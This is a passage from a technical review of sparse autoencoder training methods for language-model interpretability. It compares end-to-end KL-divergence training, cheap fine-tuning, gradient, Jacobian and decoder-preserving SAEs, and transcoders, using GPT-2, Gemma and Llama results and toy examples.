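$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The number $\varphi$ sets how strongly training favours sparsity, and $\beta$ sets the weight of errors at later layers ("ds" stands for "downstream"). Gradients pass back from the output through the later layers, but those layers are frozen, so training changes only the dictionary. Below, "KL-only SAE" means one trained on the first loss, "later-layer SAE" means one trained on the second, and "local SAE" means the standard kind.

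Neither loss contains $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2$, the reconstruction error at the dictionary's own layer. Braun and colleagues left it out so that the dictionary could drop whatever the later layers don't use. Later papers often describe the method differently. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, writes that it used "KL+MSE loss throughout training", which fits the later-layer SAE only if the MSE is measured at later layers. Chaudhary and Geiger present the KL divergence as an addition to the standard loss. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, correctly say that the KL divergence replaces reconstruction error.

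Adding the squared error at the dictionary's own layer to the loss can change what the dictionary learns. In the toy case, covering $v$ instead of $u$ increases the squared error by 99 and reduces the KL divergence by only 0.51, so with both terms in the loss, the latent covers $v$ only if the KL divergence has a weight of about 194 or more. Results for a loss that includes both terms are therefore weak evidence about Braun and colleagues' method, and vice versa.

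### Fewer active latents for the same loss

Most of the experiments use the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. The residual stream has 768 coordinates, and each dictionary starts with 46,080 latents, 60 times as many. Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on 400,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and varied the sparsity weight to plot added cross-entropy against L0. For any L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end SAEs added less than 45% as much cross-entropy as the local SAE.

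They then picked dictionaries with similar added cross-entropy to compare in detail. The table gives the L0 of each, with the added cross-entropy in parentheses. The original model's cross-entropy is 3.139.

| Layer | Local | KL-only | Later-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.145) | 27.5 (0.144) | 36.8 (0.125) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

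At layer 6, the local SAE uses 2.5 times as many active latents as the KL-only SAE and 1.9 times as many as the later-layer SAE. The later-layer SAE also adds less cross-entropy than the local one, so the second ratio would be somewhat higher if both added exactly the same amount. At layer 10, the matched comparison overstates the advantage of the end-to-end SAEs, because both add more cross-entropy than the local SAE. Another comparison at that layer suggests a smaller advantage than at layer 6. The KL-only SAE with an L0 of 62.3 added 0.131 to the cross-entropy, which is 65% of the 0.202 added by a local SAE with an L0 of 74.9.

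The end-to-end dictionaries also use fewer latents overall. At layer 6, about 26,000 of the local SAE's latents are active at least once in a sample of 500,000 tokens, compared with 22,000 for the KL-only SAE and 15,000 for the later-layer SAE. I put less weight on these counts because Braun and colleagues could reduce them for every kind of SAE by raising the learning rate.

End-to-end training takes roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a local SAE. At layer 2, it took about 12.5 hours on one GPU, compared with under 4 hours for the local SAE. At layer 10, it took about 10 hours, compared with about 5. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the advantage by itself, because the local SAE's curve barely improved with a larger dictionary or twice as much training data. Braun and colleagues did not run significance tests on the curves across random seeds because that would have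 taken too much computation, but a few repeated runs gave similar losses.

The sparsity penalty could also explain some of the end-to-end SAE's advantage. The penalty shrinks activations, which worsens a local SAE's reconstruction. An end-to-end SAE can shrink its output with little effect on later layers because GPT-2 normalises the input to each layer. This part of the advantage might disappear with a TopK encoder.

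Later experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that this explanation is probably incomplete. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on two newer models, using either squared error or KL divergence. In Gemma-2 2B, the model with the local SAE in place took 59 hours of training to reach a cross-entropy of 2.60 and never reached 2.59. With the end-to-end SAE, it reached 2.60 after 37 hours and 2.57 after 243. In Llama-3.2 1B, the end-to-end SAE also reached losses that the local one never did, although the first of these took 96 hours.

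### How the latents differ

A local SAE tends to split one pattern across many narrow latents. At layer 6, it has separate latents for "by" in "goes by", "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the later-layer SAE has latents that respond to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Split latents usually have similar decoder directions, so Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary (1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). The average was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the KL-only SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the later-layer SAE.

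The examples give mixed evidence on whether the local SAE wastes latents on distinctions that the model doesn't use. One local latent responds to full stops in baking recipes, where the next word may be "Then" or "Afterwards", and another responds to full stops in technical writing, where it may be "Additionally". These distinctions help to predict the next word. The later-layer SAE also seems to split more finely in one respect. In a region of latents that mostly respond to the marker between documents, the later-layer SAE has 48 latents and the local SAE has 2.

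The KL-only SAE learns quite different directions when training starts from a different random seed, while the local and later-layer SAEs learn similar ones each time. A loss based only on the output should produce some instability, because a decoder direction can change in ways that the later layers ignore without affecting the loss. But local SAEs are not reliably stable either. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found little agreement early in training, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that standard SAEs diverge more as they get larger. The stability that Braun and colleagues report may depend on their dictionary size and training length.

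Training on the output did not make the latents harder to interpret, at least for the later-layer SAE. An automated interpretability test covered about 200 latents per dictionary, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the explanations and GPT-3.5 Turbo making the predictions. Dictionaries with similar L0 scored about the same. When Braun and colleagues matched dictionaries by added cross-entropy, the later-layer SAE scored higher than the local SAE by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The local SAE in those pairs has about twice as many active latents, so the higher scores may reflect sparsity more than the training objective. The comparison leaves out the KL-only SAE, whose latents are the least similar to those of a standard SAE.

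### The same output by another route

The main objection to end-to-end training is that later layers can produce the same output in more than one way. Freezing them doesn't prevent this, because the dictionary supplies their input, and it might learn to supply inputs that trigger computations these layers can perform but normally don't. Braun and colleagues raise this concern themselves.

Adding a third coordinate $w$ to the toy case shows how this could happen. It is zero on all ordinary text, but the later layers respond to the sum $v + w$, so they would treat a nonzero $w$ just like $v$. A dictionary could write the value of $v$ into $w$, leave $v$ at zero, and still have zero KL divergence. The latent would also pass an interchange intervention, because swapping it between two inputs would change the answer correctly, even though it would point in a direction that the original model never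 uses.

In GPT-2, the squared error at every later layer is much larger with the KL-only SAE in place than with a local SAE that does equal damage to the predictions, which gives some reason for concern. According to Karvonen, training on KL divergence alone worsens reconstruction because a model has several plausible activation paths to the same output.

Part of the error arises because the SAE's output vectors are shorter than the originals. Excluding the first token, the KL-only SAE's output has on average 67% of the original vector's length at layer 2, 31% at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10, while the local SAE's has at least 91% at each layer. Normalisation lets the model work with a short vector, but later layers' outputs then make up too large a share of the total when they are added to it. When Braun and colleagues normalised the vectors before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs explained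 much more of the variance at later layers, but the overall comparison between the three kinds of SAE changed little.

A large error at later layers doesn't prove that the model is computing its answer differently, though. In the toy case, the latent that correctly covers $v$ leaves a squared error of 100 because it drops $u$. The residual stream would carry this error to every later layer that doesn't remove it, even though the model computes its answer exactly as before. The instability across seeds also has two possible explanations. Many sets of latents produce nearly the same output, which could be because the model can reach that output through many different computations, or because the sets differ harmlessly in how they fill in what the model ignores.

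### What the later-layer term adds

Braun and colleagues introduced the later-layer SAE to make the model less likely to reach its output by a different route through the later layers. Its errors at those layers are extremely close to the local SAE's, though it uses 36.8 active latents where the local SAE uses 69.4. Its latents also resemble the local SAE's more than the KL-only SAE's latents do, except for a group that points in very different directions.

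Matching the later residual-stream vectors is a strong constraint in principle, because the difference between successive vectors is exactly what a layer contributed. If all the vectors after the dictionary matched the originals perfectly, every later layer would have to make its normal contribution, except that the first would also have to compensate for its altered input. But in GPT-2 the match is only as good as the local SAE's, which is far from perfect, and a small change in the computational path can be obscured by larger errors in the squared-error loss.

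The toy case shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the next layer passes $u$, $v$ and $w$ on unchanged. A latent that correctly covers $v$ leaves a squared error of 100 at that layer. One that moves $v$ into $w$ leaves 102, because both $v$ and $w$ are wrong by 1. One that covers the useless $u$ leaves only 1. So the later-layer term penalises the false route only slightly more than the correct one, and it penalises omitting $u$ far more. If the term's weight is above about 0.005 relative to the KL divergence, the dictionary goes back to covering $u$.

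Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage latents that are less functionally important. They did little tuning of its weight, which they set to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 at layer 10. The end-to-end SAE that dropped GPT-2's high-variance direction was a later-layer SAE at layer 10, where the weight was 50 times smaller. The later-layer SAEs at layers 2 and 6 may not drop such directions as readily.

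The later-layer SAE still reconstructs poorly at its own layer. Chaudhary and Geiger measured squared error at city names in GPT-2 small, and both kinds of end-to-end SAE had 2 to 16 times as much as two publicly available SAEs trained on reconstruction. This is expected given the loss, and the shortened vectors account for some of it. An experimenter who decodes the latents without adding the error back therefore gives the next layer a very unusual vector.

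### Is a low output loss still good evidence?

Before end-to-end training, researchers trained SAEs on a different objective and used the added cross-entropy to judge them. Training on the output makes this measure a target, which risks making it a worse measure (Goodhart's law). Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

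I think this reply succeeds if the goal is to preserve the output. A dictionary that leaves out half of what the model needs can't give a complete explanation, however tidy its latents are. But the reply doesn't restore output loss as independent evidence that the latents are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts were frozen at random values, and found similar cross-entropy and KL divergence. If dictionaries that have learned much less can score as well, a good score is weak evidence of what a dictionary has learned. These SAEs were not trained end-to-end, so the result is about the measure, not Braun and colleagues' dictionaries.

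An average over ordinary text can also hide failures on particular tasks. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a different training objective lowered KL divergence on web text by 1% to 3% in three pairs of GPT-2 dictionaries, but this did not mean that the dictionaries preserved the model's behaviour equally well on specific tasks.

In the conference version of their paper, Braun and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form survives when an SAE's output replaces the activation, using 1,000 examples of each of four sentence types. Among the layer-6 dictionaries with similar added cross-entropy, the local SAE preserved 96% of the preference in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", and the later-layer SAE preserved 79%. The figures were reversed for sentences like "The athletes that the managers like do". The KL-only SAE stayed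 close to 100% on both types (95% and 105%) but did worse than the local SAE on the other two.

Braun and colleagues also kept only the latents with the largest effect on the verb and set the rest to their average values. The KL-only SAE, which is the most exposed to the objection about routes, needed comparatively few latents to preserve most of the preference. The later-layer SAE, which was designed to answer that objection, needed more, about as many as the local SAE. Braun and colleagues call the verb tests inconclusive and suggest that single tasks may be too noisy to separate the training methods. On RAVEL, which is closer to what DAS measures, both kinds of end-to-end SAE scored below raw neurons in Chaudhary and Geiger's tests.

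## Can a cheaper version of end-to-end training do the same work?

An SAE trained on squared error can match the output loss of end-to-end training if KL divergence is added to the loss for only a short final stretch. Karvonen showed this in Gemma-2 2B, where the final stretch took 5% of the training tokens and worked at all but the sparsest setting he tried. Much of the gain seems to come from correcting a simple error that many latents share, so the gain is weak evidence that the latents themselves have improved.

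### Matching the model and predicting the text

The two measures of output loss, KL divergence and added next-token cross-entropy, can disagree. In a given context, let $t_i$ be the frequency with which token $i$ really comes next, $p_i$ the probability that the original model gives it, and $q_i$ the probability that the model gives it with the dictionary in place. Then

$$\text{added cross-entropy} = \sum_i t_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

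Added cross-entropy and KL divergence both average the same log ratios, but added cross-entropy weights them by token frequencies in the text and KL divergence by the model's probabilities. The two measures are equal if those weights match exactly. Otherwise they can differ a lot, because only added cross-entropy can be negative.

Suppose "yes" follows a certain question 90% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.6. A dictionary that raises this probability to 0.9 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.23, but the resulting KL divergence from the model's original output is 0.31. Training on next-token cross-entropy would favour this change, so the latents would partly describe a better model than the one under study. KL divergence is lowest when the dictionary reproduces the model's predictions, including its mistakes, as an explanation of the model should.

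An SAE's reconstruction can achieve lower cross-entropy than the original model even when the SAE wasn't trained on the model's output. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single TopK SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, it used gradients to estimate which layer's activation vector mattered most for predicting the next token, and replaced only that vector with its reconstruction. With 64 active latents, this lowered cross-entropy by 0.20 compared with the untouched model, whereas a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. But the KL divergence was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for the standard SAE. The choice of layer depended on the true next token, which could have leaked the answer, but the reduction was almost the same (0.21) when the choice depended on the model's own top prediction instead.

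Zeng and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, on squared error plus KL divergence. The KL divergence fell by 80%, from 495 to 98, and the reconstruction now raised cross-entropy by 0.07 instead of lowering it by 0.20. They take this as evidence that the original improvement depended on how they chose layers. I don't think the test can establish that, because training the output to match the original model's would remove an improvement whatever its cause. The test does show that changing the decoder can change the output substantially while every latent keeps its activations, although the KL divergence started unusually high.

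### Twenty-five million tokens of fine-tuning

Karvonen first trains an SAE on squared error and then fine-tunes it for 25 million tokens on

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}},$$

recalculating $\alpha$ for every batch. The two terms therefore always have the same size, and the total is as large as the squared error was on its own. Without this balancing, someone would have to tune a weight for each case, since the ratio between the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. The balancing also keeps the sparsity penalty of a ReLU SAE in proportion to the rest of the loss. The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise the second term would simply equal the squared error, and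 the KL divergence would have almost no influence.

Most of the savings in compute come from how researchers collect activations. For a standard SAE, they can run the language model once, stop at the layer they need, shuffle the stored vectors and use them to train many dictionaries. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the model at every step, has to run every layer, and can't shuffle tokens or share this work between dictionaries. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute with end-to-end training. The difference in total training time is smaller, because training the dictionary also takes time. In his comparison, the short fine-tune cut total time by about half.

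The test used dictionaries with 65,000 latents in Gemma-2 2B, each trained on 500 million tokens in total. Fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the model with the dictionary in place. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, it did as well as full end-to-end training or better. With 20 it did worse, and the loss was still falling when training stopped. At 160, training on squared error alone already did about as well as end-to-end training, so there was little improvement for fine-tuning to match. The result also held for one small dictionary in Pythia-160M.

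The end-to-end dictionaries in these comparisons were also trained on squared error at their own layer, unlike those of Braun and colleagues. Karvonen did try fine-tuning on KL divergence alone, which gave practically the same validation loss as the combined objective but a much worse squared error. So, at least when training starts from a standard SAE, a dictionary can improve the output about equally well whether or not its reconstructions move far from the original activations. This is a good reason to keep squared error in the loss, since a large reconstruction error doesn't improve the output here and makes it harder to tell whether the later layers are working normally.

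### A simple error that many latents share

Karvonen also looked for the smallest change that would give a similar improvement. He used low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to it. A rank-2 adapter can change the matrix's output along only two directions. For an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2 2B's 2,304-coordinate activations, the decoder has 151 million weights, and a rank-2 adapter for it has about 136,000. The results below are for a TopK SAE of this size with 80 active latents.

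| What training changes | Improvement in cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| All of the SAE's weights | Taken as 100% |
| A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights | More than half |
| A low-rank linear map, or a small neural network, applied to the SAE's output | About 60% |
| Adapters in every layer of the language model | Slightly less than 100% |
| Adapters only in the layers after the SAE | Much less than 100% |

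The linear map is the easiest to interpret. It turns the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ into $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices. Since $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of decoder directions $w_i$ plus a bias, this gives exactly the same result as replacing each direction with

$$w_i' = (I + UV)\,w_i$$

and adjusting the bias in the same way. The encoder stays the same, so every latent is active on the same tokens as before, with the same value. All that changes is what each latent adds to the reconstruction, and the same small correction applies to all of them. That is enough for about 60% of the gain.

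This limits how much the gain can help in a comparison with DAS. If a latent already tracks a city's country but its decoder direction is slightly wrong, the map could make swapping it more effective, but if the country is spread over hundreds of latents, the map can't gather it into one. Output loss can therefore improve this much without any improvement in what the individual latents represent. This probably helps explain why fine-tuning changed the SAEBench scores of TopK SAEs only slightly and inconsistently, with a small drop on RAVEL, although it raised the RAVEL scores of ReLU SAEs.

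Karvonen's other argument for a shared error is that applying the linear map or the small network to an SAE he had already fine-tuned brought almost no further improvement. For the linear map, there was no reason to expect a further gain even if the original SAE had many unrelated errors, because fine-tuning all the weights can already produce any decoder that the map can. The result for the small network is better evidence, because its nonlinear changes can't be absorbed into the decoder.

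Nobody has identified the error. It can't be shrinkage, because these tests used a TopK SAE. The error may lie more in the decoder than in the encoder, because the decoder's directions rotated more during fine-tuning in three of the four configurations that Karvonen compared. The encoder's directions rotated more in the fourth, a ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents. The simple corrections leave up to 40% of the gain unexplained, and some of that could come from changes in what the latents respond to.

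### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Chen and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar improvement by adapting the model instead of the SAE. They put a frozen SAE into the model, added low-rank adapters to the model's attention and MLP weights, and trained the adapters to reduce the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE in place. Training on only 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap for Gemma Scope SAEs, in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

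These tests adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changes to earlier layers could have made more latents active. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so they can't recover what the dictionary left out, except by guessing it from what remains. A large part of the gap must therefore come from information that the reconstruction contains but the original layers don't use correctly. Adapting only the next layer achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, which again suggests that the correction is fairly simple. However, the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

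To check whether the adapted model reaches its predictions in an unusual way, Chen and colleagues compared its later activation vectors with the originals, and found that the adapters brought them slightly closer. In Gemma-2 2B, their method took 12 hours, including the SAE's own training, to reach a loss that took end-to-end training 243 hours. In Llama-3.2 1B, however, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss (2.67) than the adapted model (2.70).

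The drawback is that the latents now belong to a different model. With the SAE removed, the adapted models still did about as well as the originals on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score went from 49.3 to 50.0 in Gemma-2 2B and from 70.0 to 68.8 in the 9-billion-parameter version. But models with similar scores can compute their answers differently. A fair comparison with DAS would have to run both methods on the adapted model, or show that swapping a latent has the same effect in the original one.

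Adaptation is probably most useful for inserting several SAEs at once, since their errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1 8B, the cross-entropy was 7.83, and adapters reduced it to 2.78. For a single dictionary, fine-tuning the SAE seems preferable, as it gave slightly better results than adapters in Karvonen's tests and doesn't change the model.

### What squared error gets wrong

The difference between squared error and KL divergence has a simple form when the error is small. Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the error, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits (the scores that become next-token probabilities) with respect to the activation vector. The error then changes the logits by approximately $\delta = Je$. Substituting the new logits into the definition of KL divergence gives

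$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i .$$

This is zero when $\delta = 0$. Its first derivative is also zero there, because KL divergence can't be negative and so has its minimum at that point. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} S\,\delta, \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}.$$

The matrix $S$ is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution, which measures how much a small change in the logits alters the distribution. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) uses the same expansion to analyse a method for making language models run faster. Replacing $\delta$ with $Je$ gives

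$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top} H e, \qquad H = J^{\top} S J ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix written as $F$ earlier. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence gives the same quadratic term, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out, so for small errors it doesn't matter which order a training loss uses.

The expression $\delta^{\top} S \delta$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It is therefore zero when an error raises every logit by the same amount, and large when an error changes the logits of two likely tokens in opposite directions. Squared error is the special case in which $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

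Real models are far from this case. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in cross-entropy. The change was only weakly related to the perturbation's size, and could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. A first-order estimate from the gradient predicted the change better than size did, especially for small perturbations and at later layers.

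The two-coordinate example shows both the value of the approximation and its limits. Its probabilities for "yes" (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 when $v$ is 1, 0 and −1) fit log-odds of $2.197v$. At $v = 1$, this makes

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 2.197^2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.43 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Errors in $u$, which the later layers ignore, have no cost, as they should. If the dictionary lowers $v$ by 0.1, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.0022, and the true value is 0.0023. But if the dictionary drops $v$ completely, the approximation gives 0.22 and the true value is 0.37. (The earlier figure of 0.51 is the KL divergence with $p$ and $q$ swapped, which makes a difference for an error this large.)

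A real dictionary's errors can also be too large for local estimates to be accurate. Zeng and colleagues split their SAE's error into a part along the gradient of the next token's log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, the perpendicular part has no effect on the prediction, but adding it back to the reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.33.

Training on KL divergence avoids the approximation, but requires running the later layers at every training step. Computing $H$ directly would be no easier, because it differs from token to token and depends on the derivative of every logit. Gradient-weighted, Jacobian and decoder-preserving SAEs each add something else to squared error, and none minimises $e^{\top} H e$.

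### Using gradients to choose latents

Olmo and colleagues keep squared error as the loss but change which latents a TopK SAE may use. Instead of the $k$ largest activations, their gradient SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values of

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,\lvert w_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \rvert\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the model's next-token loss and $\beta$ sets how much the gradient counts. The product of $z_i$ and the gradient term estimates how much the loss would change if latent $i$ were switched off. In the toy case, suppose a dictionary has one latent for $u$ with activation 10 and one for $v$ with activation 1, and may keep only one of them. The standard encoder keeps $u$. The gradient along $u$ is zero and the gradient along $v$ is 0.22 in size if the right answer is "yes", so the gradient SAE keeps $v$ for any $\beta$ above 41. Olmo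 and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000.

In GPT-2 small, the gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as standard ones and increased the model's cross-entropy slightly less. With 32 latents active per token, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were inactive for at least five batches in a row, compared with 43% for the standard SAE and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Three people who judged latents without knowing which SAE they came from found the gradient and standard SAEs about equally interpretable and the end-to-end SAE slightly less so. The gradient SAEs' clearest advantage was in steering the model's output by adding a latent's direction to the activation vector.

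The gradient depends on which token comes next, so two identical activation vectors could have different active latents if their texts continue differently. This makes it awkward to treat latents as the model's variables, because the next token isn't yet available to the model when it computes the vector. The gradient also becomes small when the model confidently predicts the correct token, so it is then little help in identifying which latents produced that prediction. And it describes only the effect of small changes, while some evidence suggests that GPT-2's output changes unusually little very close to a real activation. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that in such regions the gradient may not show how the model responds to larger changes.

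### Making the connections sparse

Jacobian SAEs use derivatives to simplify the computation between two dictionaries. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one TopK SAE on an MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$. The latents of the first then determine those of the second through the MLP. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left\lvert \frac{\partial z^{(y)}_i}{\partial z^{(x)}_j} \right\rvert .$$

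The last term penalises each output latent for depending on many input latents. With 32,000 latents on each side and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full set of derivatives would have about a trillion entries. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ derivatives per token need computing, or 1,024 for $k = 32$. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one standard SAE, so the extra term adds little training time beyond what the second dictionary requires.

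In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. Reconstruction and output loss became only slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores were similar. A derivative describes only small changes, but here it generally predicted larger ones too. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. The penalty also made the derivatives much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that it picks up some learned structure.

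A pair of dictionaries with sparse connections could still represent the wrong things. Both reconstruction terms treat all directions equally, so a high-variance direction like $u$ would still take up latents even if nothing after the MLP used it. The derivatives cover only a single MLP and don't show whether a latent affects the model's answer. Farnik and colleagues also found that the penalty makes the connections more linear than those between standard SAEs, so some of the simplicity comes from the choice of dictionary.

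### Preserving what a linear probe can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* takes a different approach, which uses neither the later layers nor their gradients. It is based on linear probes, simple models that predict some property from activation vectors. Let the rows of $X$ be the activation vectors of $n$ tokens and those of $\hat{X}$ their reconstructions. For any list of target values, a probe fitted to $X$ by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) makes predictions by applying the matrix

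$$K_X = X\,(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top}$$

to the targets. The training loss adds a measure of the difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$ to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert (K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\,Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_X Y \rVert_F^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

In the language-model experiments, $Y$ contains random targets, so the experiments need no labels. The loss must keep the squared error because a newly fitted probe can compensate for any rotation of the activation space. A rotated reconstruction would therefore make the second term zero, even though the frozen later layers couldn't use that reconstruction.

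The new probe term changes the penalty for losing a direction. In a simplified version without sparsity, squared error gives a penalty equal to the direction's variance $\sigma^2$, while the probe term gives $\big(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)\big)^2$, which never exceeds 1. In the toy case with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for losing $u$ is 100 times the penalty for losing $v$ under squared error, but only about 4 times under the probe term. A dictionary with one latent would still represent $u$, because the probe term doesn't depend on which directions the model uses. The paper therefore warns against treating the loss as a Fisher metric, and it gives no guarantee about the frozen model.

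The experiments support this caution. Across three pairs of GPT-2 dictionaries with nearly identical squared error and sparsity, the new loss reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6% to 11.4%. The new dictionary did clearly better on about two-thirds of random targets, and the standard one did better on about 9%. The KL divergence on ordinary text fell only slightly. On sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new dictionaries than with the standard ones. In a separate pair trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did marginally worse with the new loss, so the extra information had not become concentrated in a few latents.

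The loss can favour particular information, but someone must specify in advance what to preserve, as with DAS. In a test on synthetic data, using targets from a chosen subspace reduced disagreement on new combinations from that subspace by 25%, without worsening reconstruction.

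## What do transcoders capture that autoencoders do not?

An SAE placed after an MLP describes what the MLP added to the residual stream. A transcoder also describes how that output depends on the MLP's input, because it predicts the output from the input. Researchers can then work out part of the connection between latents in different layers from the weights alone. Published comparisons disagree on whether transcoders preserve the model's predictions better than SAEs do. It is also unclear how much transcoders add to the MLPs they are trained to approximate. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that near-copies of single MLP neurons account for more than half of the latent activity in the later layers of many public transcoders.

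### Predicting an MLP's output

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a transcoder with input $x$ computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

An SAE for MLP outputs has the same form as a transcoder, but $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is both its input and its target, so it might be expected to reproduce the output more accurately. The transcoder predicts the output from $x$, so its latents show which features of the input lead to which parts of the output.

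A transcoder is still trained on squared error, so if an MLP writes a large component that later layers ignore, like $u$ in the earlier example, the transcoder will devote latents to it just as an SAE does. The loss requires its latents to account for the computation of one MLP, but not to affect the model's answer.

It is harder to get the same information from a pair of SAEs, one before the MLP and one after it. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and latents A and B each add 2 to that input when active. If only A is active, the neuron stays at zero. If B is already active, adding A raises the input from 2 to 4 and the output from 0 to 1. The effect of A therefore depends on B, and a real SAE latent usually acts through many neurons. Jacobian SAEs reduce the number of such dependencies, but the derivatives still have to be computed separately for each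 token.

### A fixed weight times an activation

Take a latent $i$ in one transcoder, with decoder direction $d_i$, and a latent $j$ in the transcoder of a later layer, with encoder direction $e_j$ (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$). The activation of $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot r + b_j)$, where $r$ is the residual stream, the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. If the first transcoder approximates its MLP well, one part of that sum is $z_i d_i$. Latent $i$ therefore contributes

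$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the total that enters the ReLU. The activation $z_i$ changes from token to token, but the weight $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every text.

For example, suppose a latent for Paris has the decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a later latent for France has the encoder direction $(2, -0.5)$ and a bias of −1. The weight between them is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If the Paris latent's activation is 5, it contributes 4, and the France latent's activation is $4 - 1 = 3$. In a text about Texas, another latent with the decoder direction $(0, 1)$ may also be active. Its weight to the France latent is −0.5, so an activation of 4 contributes −2 and reduces the France latent's activation to 1. An activation of 8 would contribute −4 and make the France latent inactive. Removing the Paris latent would then have no effect on the France latent, although the weight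 between them is still 0.8.

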